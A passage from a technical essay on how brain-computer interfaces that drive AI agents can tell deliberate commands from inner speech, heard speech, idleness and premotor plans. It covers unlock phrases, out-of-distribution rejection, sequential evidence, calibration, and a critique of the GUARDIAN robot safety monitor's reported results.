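Dividing by the distance between the centres gives v a length of one. The position of new brain activity along v then indicates whether the person is trying to speak a word, largely regardless of which word it is.

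The gap between attempted and imagined versions of a word was about as large as the typical distance between two different words, and larger in Harrell's case. It was also present in T17, who cannot move any of the muscles used for speech. The signal therefore seems to reflect the intention to speak, and even a fully paralysed person might be able to use it.

To check what the dimension contributes, the researchers removed it. For each recording x they subtracted the part that lies along v:

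$$x_{\text{res}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

This closes the gap between the centres of the attempted and imagined clusters and changes nothing else. A classifier that had rarely confused attempted with imagined words still identified the word about as well as before, but it became significantly worse at telling whether the person had attempted or imagined it, and often mistook an attempted "ban" for an imagined one. It did not fail completely, perhaps because the imagined cluster was still smaller than the attempted one.

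Average neural activity drifts over time, so if a person attempts words in one block of trials and imagines them in the next, part of the measured difference may be drift. The study solved this by mixing attempted and imagined words at random within each block, but a user's daily speech can't be arranged that way. A gate that relied on a fixed point along v would probably need frequent recalibration. Otherwise, drift could make rest look like an attempt to speak, or an attempt look like rest.

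### Training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence

The first safeguard in the study is for systems that decode attempted speech. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder's neural network outputs a probability for each of 39 phonemes and for silence. Designers normally train it only on attempted sentences, labelled with their phonemes. Kunz and colleagues added recordings of imagined sentences, all labelled as silence. To do well on both sets, the network has to learn to distinguish attempted from imagined speech, and the motor-intent dimension is one difference it can use.

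The researchers trained decoders both ways on recordings from T12, Harrell and T16, holding out the last 30 attempted and last 30 imagined sentences for testing. They counted an imagined sentence as a failure if the decoder produced even one phoneme. The retrained decoders were about as accurate as before on attempted speech and largely produced no output during inner speech. The ordinary decoder had given similar phoneme probabilities for the attempted and imagined versions of the same sentence, and retraining greatly reduced that similarity.

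These results are promising but limited. The team tested the method on recordings and has not yet tried it in real time. With only thirty imagined sentences per person, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The imagined sentences in both training and testing were prompted and built from the same 50 words. Reading a letter or having a song stuck in one's head may produce signals unlike those the network was trained on.

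The larger difficulty is fatigue, because the user has to give every command by attempted speech. A user who puts less and less effort into each attempt, as Harrell did when he stopped using his voice, may produce brain activity closer to the kind the network was trained to ignore. The system would then miss commands late in the day, when the user is least able to repeat them.

Training on silence also does not help with the woman's remark to her sister about the electricity bill. She is attempting to speak, so the decoder should and will produce the sentence.

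### Words that the user only hears

A decoder has to learn to ignore other people's speech as well as the user's inner speech. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested what happens when someone else is talking. Their five participants had epilepsy, could speak normally, and had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The researchers trained a decoder on brain recordings of each person saying the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti" and resting. They then ran it on brain recordings of the same person watching and hearing a woman say the syllables.

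During rests in the speaking task, the decoder wrongly detected a syllable in fewer than 1% of segments. While people listened, it did so in an average of 37% of segments, and individual results ranged from 4% to 93%. Differences between recordings, some of which were made on different days, accounted for part of this rate. After the researchers adjusted for the level of activity at rest in each task, the average fell to 21%. Silent mouthing is closer to how a paralysed person would use a decoder, and for a decoder trained on silently mouthed syllables, the adjusted average was 16%.

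An ordinary test of this decoder would have missed the problem because it would have covered only speaking and resting, not listening. A person with an implant spends much of the day listening to other people, often just before she wants to speak.

Schippers and colleagues propose adding "perceived speech" as a category that the decoder recognises and discards, or checking for it separately before decoding. Their classifier for distinguishing speaking, listening and rest was right about 91% of the time, but about three quarters of the segments were rest, so always answering "rest" would have scored around 75%. The signal clearly carries the distinction, but this classifier is too unreliable to safeguard a payment.

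It is unclear how far the results apply to implants that decode whole sentences for people who cannot speak. Isolated syllables give a decoder little information, and a longer stretch of speech might be easier to recognise as someone else's. The approach resembles training on silence and has the same weakness, which is that designers have to think of each idle activity in advance and collect examples of it.

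### The unlock phrase

Training the decoder to ignore inner speech doesn't help a user who gives commands by inner speech. Kunz and colleagues therefore tested an unlock phrase. They chose "chitty chitty bang bang", which the decoder treated as a single word, because it has a distinctive sequence of sounds and people seldom think it by accident. Willett suggested "as above, so below" to Goldman as another example.

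The neural network, trained on sentences with and without the phrase at the start, turned T12's inner speech into phonemes. A language model with the phrase in its vocabulary then looked for the most likely words. The software suppressed all output unless those words included the phrase.

T12 imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the phrase in front and once without. An asterisk on the screen signaled when to include it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%; 95% confidence interval, 93.23% to 99.97%).

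The system's success rate of more than 98% covers both recognising the phrase when it was present and staying closed when it was absent. NINDS, the US government's institute for research on neurological disorders, summarises it as how often the system recognised the phrase. A gate's false-accept rate is how often it passes a command the user did not mean to send, and its false-reject rate is how often it blocks one the user did. With one failure in total, the system let through at most one of the 40 sentences that lacked the phrase. Forty sentences are too few to rule out a false-accept rate of several per cent, which would matter a great deal on a day when the user gives few commands.

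The test was also easier than daily life. Half of the trials contained the phrase, and the researchers had set the phrase's probability in the language model to match. At home, the phrase would come before only a tiny share of the words someone thinks. Designers could lower that probability, which should reduce false openings but also cause more missed ones. The sentences without the phrase came from the same 50-word vocabulary, so the test did not include free thought, reading or conversation. All 80 trials came from one person on one day.

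Unlocking the system did not make the decoding that followed more accurate. In the trials where T12 unlocked it, the word error rate was 43.45%, even with only 50 possible words. If each word were independently wrong at that rate, a four-word command such as "Pay the electricity bill" would be decoded correctly about one time in ten.

### What an unlocked system still does not know

A rare phrase prevents accidental openings only while it stays rare, and a phrase that the woman uses 20 times a day will often be on her mind. She may rehearse it before a difficult task, explain it to a new carer or remember it when she sees the film's title in a television guide. The decoder could classify any of these as a request to open. Her carer might also open the system by saying the phrase aloud, because heard and imagined words produce similar activity in motor cortex. Kunz and colleagues did not test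 any of these cases, but it would be fairly simple to have participants read the phrase, listen to it and talk about it, and to count how often the system opens.

Designers also have to decide how long the system should stay unlocked. In T12's test, the phrase unlocked the system for one sentence, and the next trial began locked. Scientific American describes the phrase as a way to start or stop transcription, but the published test measured only whether the phrase started it. With an agent, locking reliably may matter even more than unlocking reliably. If the user has to lock the system herself and it fails to detect her locking phrase, she may believe she is thinking in private while it continues to take commands.

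Locking the agent again after every sentence limits how much inner speech reaches it, but some can still get through. Suppose the woman unlocks the agent to ask about tomorrow's weather. Before she asks, she notices the electricity bill on the table and thinks "I must pay that today." She unlocked the agent deliberately and the decoder got every word right, but the agent has received a command she did not mean to send.

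The two safeguards would cover more cases together than either does alone. Suppose a decoder has learned to ignore inner speech, and the user has to attempt to say both the unlock phrase and the command. Merely thinking the phrase should then not unlock the system. A remark to her sister would not reach the agent unless she had just unlocked the system, and her thought about the bill would not reach it either. Kunz and colleagues tested the two methods separately, for different kinds of interface, so the combination is untried. Requiring attempted speech would also bring back the effort that made participants prefer inner speech.

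### Detecting the intention automatically

The alternative to a phrase is a detector that recognises when the user starts trying to speak, like the one that replaced Kenneth's button. *Distributed cortico-subcortical networks enable robust speech state detection from sparse intracranial recordings* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from the brain activity of four Mandarin speakers with epilepsy, recorded through thin electrodes deep in their brains. The participants read sentences aloud while a neural network classified each tenth of a second as speech or rest. The network counted pauses within a sentence as speech, so that a gate based on it would not close halfway through a command.

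In the best cases the detector was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 70% even when the researchers left out the classical speech areas, which suggests that a detector doesn't need electrodes in one exact spot. But a detector that makes ten decisions a second at 90% accuracy is wrong once a second on average. Smoothing over several decisions would help, though accuracy fell when the researchers simulated continuous use.

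Feng and colleagues suggest that such a detector could serve as an ethical safeguard by ensuring that decoding happens only when the user means to communicate. Their experiment does not establish this, because it compared reading aloud with the moments just before, when nobody was listening to a conversation or deliberately talking in their head. A detector can do well on that comparison and still trigger decoding whenever the user thinks in words.

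Users might be able to mark speech as meant for the agent by their manner of speaking. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* (2026) reports on two people with speech implants who attempted to mouth, whisper, speak normally and speak loudly. The manner of speaking showed up in a different part of the neural activity from the phonemes, and a decoder identified it with 94% accuracy in one participant and 89% in the other. The decoder already reached 80% accuracy 640 milliseconds before speech began in one participant and 270 milliseconds before in the other, so a gate might open in time to catch the first word.

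To make synthetic voices more expressive, the researchers used attempted loudness to adjust the decoded text in real time. The same signal could let a user talk to her sister in a normal voice and to her agent in an attempted whisper. That would help when both sentences are deliberate speech but only one is a command, a case that neither silence training nor a speech detector can handle. At the accuracy reported so far, though, roughly one sentence in ten or twenty might go to the wrong listener. People also whisper to each other, so a whisper would not always be meant for the agent.

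## Detecting idleness and unfamiliar brain activity in movement-based interfaces

Many BCIs read movement instead of speech. A user with scalp electrodes might imagine moving her left hand to step through a menu and her right hand to select an item. Implants can also pick up attempted movements. For most of the day she is giving no command, but an ordinary classifier cannot recognise this because it always outputs one of the commands it was trained on.

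The classifier gives each command k a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities the classifier assigns to its options always add up to 100%. If the only options are left and right, it divides the 100% between them even when the user is thinking about something unrelated.

Ignoring low-confidence results doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Clear imagery might score 5 for the right hand and 1 for the left, which gives "right" a probability of 98%. Thoughts about dinner might score 1 and −3, because they look little like an imagined right-hand movement and even less like a left-hand one, but the difference is still 4, so "right" also gets 98%.

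Designers can add rest as a third option, but this helps only with the kinds of rest in the training recordings, which are usually made while someone sits quietly between tasks.

Early researchers mostly avoided having to detect idleness by telling users when to act. Mason and Birch (2000), in *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, aimed to build a switch that a user could operate at any time. Five men watched two balls moving on a screen and either flexed a finger or just kept watching. The researchers used real movements instead of imagined ones so that they knew exactly when each man meant to act. For four of the five, the switch detected between 38% and 81% of movements and wrongly fired in 0.3% to 11.6% of decisions made while the man was idle, depending on the man and the threshold. It made 16 decisions a second, so even a 0.3% rate means about three false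 activations a minute.

They also tested an older detector, which fired in 30% of idle periods, compared with only 3% in its original evaluation. One explanation they offer is that the original evaluation compared movement with inattentive rest, so the detector may have partly been detecting attention. Such a detector could fire while a user is reading a payment screen attentively but has not yet decided whether to pay.

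### A two-stage detector

The system in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether the user is doing anything that resembles a task, and then whether that activity resembles a known command.

The software analyzes the latest two seconds of EEG eight times a second. A small neural network estimates the probability that this window contains imagined movement, and the system does nothing if the probability is below a set threshold. This rest-or-task gate serves roughly the purpose that the motor-intent dimension might serve for speech.

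If the window passes, it goes to a second network trained only on imagined left- and right-hand movements. This network produces a raw score for each command and a list of numbers, $f_t$, that summarises the window. The system uses these to calculate how unfamiliar the activity looks. If the result is above another threshold, the system rejects the window. Otherwise, it issues the command with the higher score.

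The unfamiliarity score has three parts. Output energy measures how strongly the activity matches any of the known commands:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A higher value means a weaker match. In the earlier example, the clear imagery has an energy of about −5.0 and the thoughts about dinner have an energy of about −1.0, so this measure separates two cases that the classifier scored equally at 98%.

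The next part is the distance from the training examples. The system measures how far $f_t$ lies from the centre $\mu_c$ of the nearest command, allowing for the normal spread of the data ($\Sigma$), and averages this with the mean distance $d_i$ to the k most similar training windows:

$$S_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\min_c\,(f_t-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f_t-\mu_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i(f_t)$$

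The last part measures abrupt change over three successive windows:

$$S_{\text{change}} = \lVert f_t - 2f_{t-1} + f_{t-2}\rVert$$

A number in the summary that goes 1, 2, 3 adds nothing to the score because it changes steadily, while one that goes 1, 2, 1 adds 2. Liu and colleagues reason that the summary should vary smoothly once the user has settled into imagining a known movement, whereas unfamiliar activity may make it vary abruptly. That seems plausible, but steady unfamiliar activity would score low, and the start of a real command might score high.

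The system rescales the three parts so that they are comparable, then adds them up with equal weight.

### How well it rejects unfamiliar activity

Liu and colleagues tested the system by replaying public recordings from nine people in one dataset and four in another. The gate classified 81% of windows correctly in the first and 80% in the second, excluding the ambiguous half-second following each imagined movement. At eight decisions a second, that is about one and a half errors a second. Liu and colleagues do not report how many were false activations and how many were missed imagery. The gate detected more imagery as imagery filled more of the two-second window, so a user who starts a command has to wait for the gate to become reliable.

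For the rejection step, the researchers treated imagined foot or tongue movements as the unfamiliar activity. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar window gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Basis for rejection | Nine people | Four people |
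|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Output energy alone | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Distance alone | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Abrupt change alone | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Distance and abrupt change | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The classifier's confidence was useless for the nine people and barely better for the four. Despite its appeal in theory, output energy did no better by itself, but it improved the combined score in the smaller dataset. Individual results for the full score ranged from 0.51, which is no protection, to 0.94.

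Designers also need to know how often the system would reject a real command. Liu and colleagues don't report a false-reject rate at the threshold they chose, but the AUROC allows a rough estimate if familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold strict enough to stop 90% of unfamiliar windows would also reject about 71% of windows containing real commands. With 0.86, it would still reject about 41%. If the designers allowed only 5% false rejections, the system would stop about 18% of unfamiliar windows with an AUROC of 0.70 and 45% with 0.86.

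These estimates are for single windows, and a real system could combine several. However, imagined foot movements are a well-defined kind of unfamiliar activity. Liu and colleagues cite inner speech, wandering attention and reactions to sudden events as reasons for building the detector, but the recordings did not include any of these as test cases.

Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, found similar limits with other methods. They left one movement out of the training data and tested whether a network's uncertainty was higher for that movement than for the movements in the training data. For many people it was lower, because EEG recordings of the same movement vary so much. One of the seven methods they tested trains several networks from different starting points and uses disagreement between them as a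 sign of unfamiliarity. Another runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The best of the seven reached an AUROC of up to 0.7.

In the reported results, rejection worked better for people whose commands the network already classified well, so users with the least reliable decoders would get the least protection.

Mulder and colleagues also argue that a system should learn to handle drift in the signal for a known command rather than reject it as unfamiliar. This is hard with a distance score, since a drifted command also lies far from the training examples.

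### Waiting for more evidence

An earlier system from Liu and colleagues' university shows how easily a test can hide false activations. Wu, Li and Wu (2024), in *Motor Imagery Classification for Asynchronous EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also used one network to screen out rest and another to identify the command. Their system had no step for rejecting unfamiliar activity, so it classified any imagined movement that got past the screen as one of the known commands.

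Within the same person, average accuracy was 72%, 65% and 84% in three tests with two commands, and 50% in a test with four. Wu and colleagues had excluded people whose results were close to random. They looked only at periods when people were imagining a movement and scored the last window that passed the screen, so the system's behavior during rest did not affect the score.

The best overall threshold was 0.2, so the screen let through any window with at least a one-in-five chance of containing imagery. A threshold that low carries no penalty when false activations aren't counted, but it could be disastrous in a system connected to an agent.

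The system averaged command probabilities across successive windows for as long as they passed the screen. This improved average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each window started only ten samples after the previous one and so contained mostly the same data, which is probably much of the reason the gain was so small.

A more systematic method is to add up evidence until there is enough to act. For each window $x_i$, the system compares how likely that activity would be during a command with how likely it would be in the idle state. The logarithm of this ratio is positive if the window favours a command and negative if it favours idleness. The running total is

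$$L_n = \log\frac{P(\text{command})}{P(\text{idle})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{command})}{P(x_i\mid \text{idle})}$$

and the system acts only once $L_n$ passes a threshold. The term before the sum accounts for how rare commands are. If the system also stops when the total falls low enough to conclude that the user is idle, statisticians call the method a sequential probability ratio test. When the windows are independent, no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

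Suppose that a gate reports "task" in 80% of windows during a command and in 20% during idleness. Each "task" result then multiplies the odds of a command by four, adding 1.39 to the total, and each "rest" result divides them by four. Suppose also that the user is 1,000 times as likely to be idle as to be giving a command, which corresponds to about a minute of commands in a 16-hour day. The total starts at −6.9. With separate two-second windows that all come back as "task", the probability of a command rises as follows:

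| Windows in a row | Time | Probability of a command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.4% |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 51% |
| 8 | 16 seconds | 98.5% |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 99.9% |

After ten seconds of unbroken "task" results, the system is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. After twenty seconds, it is almost certainly right, but a real command would also produce some "rest" results, so reaching a 99.9% probability of being right would take about 33 seconds on average. In the recordings that Liu and colleagues used, people imagined each movement for only four or five seconds.

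Overlapping windows would be quicker, but they share most of their data, so the system can't count each one as new evidence. Ten windows that start 0.125 seconds apart cover just over three seconds of EEG, which is far too little to reach 99.9%.

Designers also have to limit how far the total can fall. Every idle window subtracts from it, so after an idle hour a real command could take another hour to register. A simple fix is to stop the total from falling below its starting value.

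Jiménez and Rodríguez tested a related rule with the P300, adding up the classifier's probabilities over successive rounds of flashes until the total reached a threshold. They compared it with stopping after a fixed number of rounds and with stopping once a statistical test found a clear difference. The choice of rule mattered less than how much weight the designers gave to speed. In recordings from eight people, about 90% of results reached at least 80% accuracy when α was 0.25, which favours accuracy, and about 60% did when α was 0.75.

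Their framework also applies to the example above, with ten windows as the baseline and the probability of a command standing in for accuracy. At an α of 0.25, the best score comes from stopping after eight windows, which saves four seconds but raises the chance that the command is false from 0.1% to 1.5%. That is a reasonable trade-off for scrolling through a menu but not for making a payment. The system could require the extra windows only for payments, much as some interfaces make the user hold a selection on a button.

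Waiting for more data can't correct an error that keeps repeating. If the woman daydreams about playing tennis, every window may contain imagined hand movements, and each one raises the system's estimated probability that she is giving a command.

### Plans that come before the decision to act

Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down, played an on-screen piano in a clinical trial by imagining that she was pressing the keys. Sometimes the keys seemed to press themselves. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to do so. The signals came from her posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning.

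Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, investigated the timing with Smith and another paralysed volunteer. On each trial, the volunteers got a cue either to shrug or to try to squeeze a hand. They then watched a clock hand that went round every 2.3 seconds and waited for at least one full turn. After that they could move whenever they felt the urge, and they reported where the clock hand had been when they first felt it.

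Brain activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge. The rise matched the timing of the movement better than that of the urge, although the movement was timed from muscle activity and the urge from memory. Activity specific to the planned movement had begun even earlier, soon after the cue appeared.

That early activity sometimes caused a simple classifier to decode a shrug just after the cue or shortly before the urge. The researchers had trained the classifier on rest and on the moment of movement, then applied it to every half-second of a trial. After the cue, average activity settled about halfway between rest and the boundary at which the classifier would report a movement, so ordinary variation could push activity past it.

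In another experiment, Smith chose freely among three movements and made them at her own pace. The recordings contained information about her next movement at about the time she began the current one. When the gap between movements was longer than average, this information was present at least 1.9 seconds before the next movement.

To test whether the brain activity was making the choice for Smith, the researchers asked her to decide privately, before each cue, whether to take part in that trial. She took part in 65% of 286 trials. Movement-specific activity followed the cue when she had decided to take part, and was absent or quickly suppressed when she had decided not to. Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice* quotes Aflalo as saying that the signals were part of carrying out her choice, not making it for her.

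This eases the concern about Smith's free will, but the decoder could still issue a command too early. She had decided to move at some point during the trial, not specifically when the classifier first reported a movement. A command is deliberate only if the user wants it sent immediately. Suppose the woman with the electricity bill has a parietal implant and plans to select "Pay" once she has checked the amount. While she is checking, her brain activity may already resemble the activity that accompanies the selection.

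None of the methods described so far would reliably stop that payment. A rest-or-task gate would let the activity through because she is not at rest. The rejection step might also accept it, since she is planning a movement the system recognizes. Collecting more evidence would only make the system more confident while she kept the plan in mind. All of these methods measure how closely brain activity resembles past commands, and a plan can closely resemble a command before the user has decided to carry it out.

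The user might also change her mind. Aflalo and colleagues suggest that advance signals may help people check whether a plan still makes sense and cancel it if it doesn't. If an agent acts on the plan, she loses that chance.

Neuroscientists disagree about what the early rise in activity means. Benjamin Libet, who introduced the clock method, took it as a sign that the brain had already decided unconsciously. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue that the activity fluctuates at random and that the decision comes only when the activity crosses a threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. If they are right, a decoder that responds to the beginning of the rise acts before any decision exists. Aflalo and colleagues broadly favour Schurger's kind of explanation, though they found a consistent rise that began more than 150 milliseconds before movement.

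They also corrected the decoder's timing by training it to recognise additional states, such as reacting to the cue and planning, and replacing the simple classifier with a hidden Markov model. This model combines the current signal with the probability of switching from one state to another, so it can treat planning as a stage before movement. On the same recordings, it largely confined the decoded movements to the time when the person meant to move.

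The researchers fitted the model to their experiment, in which a cue, a wait and a movement always came in that order. Daily life has no such fixed order, and someone may spend three seconds or three days planning a payment. The model would need examples of plans that people postponed or abandoned, labelled with what they intended at the time.

Acting early can be useful. Aflalo told Caltech that decoding subconscious signals might reduce the mental effort of using a BCI, and skilled typists don't consciously decide on every keystroke. When someone is playing the piano or typing, responding a few hundred milliseconds sooner may justify an occasional wrong note or letter, but taking the same risk to speed up a bank transfer would make little sense.

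Placing the electrodes elsewhere may reduce the problem. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a paralysed person whose motor cortex activity largely coincided with the moment they felt the intention to move. Motor cortex also seems to respond relatively little to other people's movements. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues recorded from two paralysed people and found that motor cortex responded strongly when they intended a hand action, but that its activity when they watched one overlapped only weakly with this response.

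Most current implants record from motor cortex, but this may change. The ethicist Nita Farahany says in the Scientific American article, first published in Nature, that BCI developers all hope to go further back, to the subconscious precursors of thought.

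## How sure the agent can be that an action is wanted

Before paying a bill, the agent needs an estimate of how likely it is that the woman wants that payment. A detector that finds signs of a command supplies only part of it. She wants the payment if she was deliberately giving a command (D), the decoder got the command right (C) and the agent understood what she meant by it (U), so

$$P(\text{wanted}) = P(D)\times P(C\mid D)\times P(U\mid D,C)$$

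The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(C | D) is the probability that the decoder got the command right, given that she was giving one. D is false if there was a false activation, C if the decoder chose the wrong command, and U if the agent misread the request. Missed commands are left out because the agent never receives them.

If each of the three probabilities is 95%, their product is 86%, and about one payment in seven is unwanted. For the product to reach 99%, each probability would have to be about 99.7%.

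### Where the estimates come from

The estimate of D depends on how often the gate passes brain activity that was not a command, how often it blocks real commands, and how often the user gives commands. To estimate C, the system can use the probabilities the decoder assigns to phonemes and words. To estimate U, the agent has to judge how many ways a request could be read. For example, a request about "the electricity bill" is ambiguous if the inbox holds two electricity bills.

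Multiplying the averages for each factor gives a misleading estimate, because the same conditions often affect all three. A tired user may produce a weaker signal, which makes gating and decoding harder, and may also give shorter and vaguer requests. Suppose each factor is 99% when the user is rested and 81% when she is tired, and she is tired half the time. Each factor then averages 90%, and multiplying the averages gives 73%. But the agent is right 97% of the time when she is rested and 53% of the time when she is tired, so an agent that relied on the 73% figure would be too cautious when she is rested and far too bold when she is tired.

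### What one detection is worth

Suppose an unlock-phrase detector is right 98.75% of the time both when the phrase is present and when it is absent, and one inner utterance in 50 is the phrase. The 98.75% matches the overall success rate in T12's unlock-phrase test, but these rates are assumptions for illustration.

Out of 8,000 inner utterances, 160 are then the phrase, and the detector catches 158 of them. It also fires on 1.25% of the other 7,840, which is 98 times. The probability that a detection is real is

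$$\frac{158}{158+98} \approx 62\%$$

If only one utterance in 1,000 were the phrase, the figure would fall to about 7%, with exactly the same detector.

If the detector is meant to catch one utterance in 50, 99% of its detections would be correct only if it fired on no more than about one in 5,000 of the other utterances. Showing that it meets this standard would take roughly 15,000 of those other utterances without a false alarm.

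The agent can be more than 62% sure that an opening was real if it also considers what follows the phrase. Suppose a usable request follows 90% of real openings but only 5% of false ones, because stray inner speech usually decodes into nonsense. If a usable request arrives, the probability that the opening was real rises to about 97%. The link between the factors helps here because the content of a command is also evidence that the user gave one. But this works only if the agent can still recognize nonsense after it has been decoded.

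### Calibration

A decoder's confidence is useful in this calculation only if it matches how often the decoder is right. In a well-calibrated decoder, about 80% of the commands with a stated probability of 80% are correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the decoder's outputs into M groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

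$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in group m and n is the total number of outputs. If a decoder reports 90% confidence on half its commands and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% confidence on the other half and gets 60% right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

Besides a low ECE, the agent needs the decoder's confidence to be higher for right commands than for wrong ones. A decoder that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every command has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the agent find the 10% that are wrong. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that current brain-to-text decoders fall short of both requirements. The paper used the correct answers to adjust a decoder's probabilities without changing its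 top choice. This alone substantially improved performance, because the language model could then use them to determine when to overrule the decoder and which alternatives to consider.

A common way to correct an overconfident decoder is temperature scaling, which divides the decoder's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant above one lowers the decoder's confidence without changing its first choice. Designers can also let the decoder abstain when it is unsure. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (Kim, Ko and Lee, 2025) combined calibration with an abstain option for commands that people spoke aloud. The system trained several networks and estimated doubt from the spread of their probabilities across commands, the gap between the top two commands and the disagreement between networks. With a stricter setting, the decoder answers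 less often, but a larger share of its answers should be right.

The confidence an agent states can also be poorly calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for confidence that language models stated in words, and 0.03 to 0.11 for the probabilities they assigned to their answers, after the researchers calibrated those probabilities. These were general-purpose models answering ordinary questions, so the figures for an agent reading decoded requests could be better or worse. Still, the agent's stated confidence would be a poor estimate of U.

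If a decoder is calibrated on a test in which the user is always giving a command, a confidence of 95% is an estimate of how likely the decoded command is to be correct when the user is giving one. An agent that treats this figure as the probability that the action is wanted assumes that the user is certainly giving a command.

### A safety monitor for a brain-controlled robot

In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, Kim and Parker Jones (2025) propose GUARDIAN, a monitor that sits between a decoder and a robot. They tested it on public EEG recordings of nine healthy people imagining movements of the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The system treats these imagined movements as commands to grasp, release, move to a place or rotate.

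GUARDIAN first looks at how evenly the decoder has spread its probabilities over the four commands. Because decoders tend to be overconfident, it mixes their probabilities p with an equal chance for every command, u:

$$\tilde p = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)u$$

It then calculates the normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the probability is on one command and 1 if all four are equally likely:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\ln 4}\sum_h \tilde p(h)\ln \tilde p(h)$$

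The robot halts if this value is 0.75 or more. It also halts if activity between 20 and 45 Hz, where muscle tension contaminates EEG, is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the person's baseline. GUARDIAN also halts the robot if the leading command switches three or more times within ten successive decoder outputs, which cover a tenth of a second.

A planner turns a command that passes these checks into a goal and a series of steps. GUARDIAN then checks that the objects are within reach, the arm's positions are safe and each step can validly follow the last. All of this takes less than a millisecond.

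Kim and Parker Jones tested four decoders that had reached accuracies of 51% to 59% during development. On the final test recordings, the decoders got only 27% to 46% of commands right, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Decoder | Commands right | ECE | Trials halted | Reported "safety rate" | Score for halting every trial | Best score using a confidence threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
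| EEGNet | 46% | 0.22 | 52% | 94% | 54% | 57% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 0.41 | 68% | 96% | 70% | 62% |
| Light CNN | 28% | 0.32 | 70% | 96% | 72% | 70% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 0.29 | 71% | 97% | 73% | 70% |

The "safety rate" is the share of trials in which the monitor halted an incorrect command or let a correct one through. A monitor that halted every trial would score 73% with the worst decoder, even though its user could never move the robot. The measure can also improve as the decoder gets worse. Over a 50-minute session, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 48% to 43% while its confidence hardly changed, and the reported safety rate rose from 93.8% to 95.2%.

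Still, 97% is well above 73%, so the metric alone doesn't explain the result. The reported figures for RealIntent imply that GUARDIAN let through 29% of trials and that about 92% of those were right. That would be very surprising with a decoder barely better than guessing, because the monitor would have to separate the correct guesses from the wrong ones. The decoders' confidence could hardly have helped. The Riemannian decoder was right 35% of the time when it was about 94% confident, and 34% of the time when it was about 35% confident. The planner's checks can establish that a cup is within reach, but not whether the user wanted to grasp it or rotate it.

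Other results in the same study support the same conclusion. With a confidence threshold alone, the best scores were 57% to 70%, and the threshold that halted every trial did just as well. These scores don't quite fit the definition, under which halting every trial should score 100% minus the decoder's accuracy. In the noise experiment, the full system had a safety rate of only 36.5% on clean signals, compared with the 94% to 97% in the main results, and Kim and Parker Jones do not explain the difference.

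GUARDIAN should also have halted every trial with the Riemannian decoder, because the normalised entropy would always exceed the limit of 0.75, but the study reports that it halted 68%. This decoder's α is 0.5, so even if it puts 100% on one command, mixing reduces this to 62.5% and gives 12.5% to each of the other three. The lowest possible normalised entropy is therefore 0.77.

These figures can't all be correct, and the 94% to 97% is the least believable. The design is stronger than the results, because muscle tension and physical impossibility are signs of problems that a decoder's confidence may miss. A fair test would report how many wrong commands the monitor lets through and how many right ones it blocks. It would also include idle periods, which these recordings of prompted movements cannot represent.

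### How a language model hides doubt

Suppose the woman says "Pay Anna fifteen pounds". The brain signal slightly favours "fifteen" over "fifty", by 60% to 40%. But she has usually paid Anna fifty, and a language model with access to her past messages rates "fifty" at 95%. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{0.40\times 0.95}{0.40\times 0.95+0.60\times 0.05} \approx 93\%$$

for "fifty". If 95% of her payments to Anna really are for fifty pounds, this is the right way to weigh the evidence. It is wrong if the language model's expectations come from other people's habits. In either case, the agent receives a clean sentence with a confidence of 93%, and cannot see that the brain signal pointed the other way.

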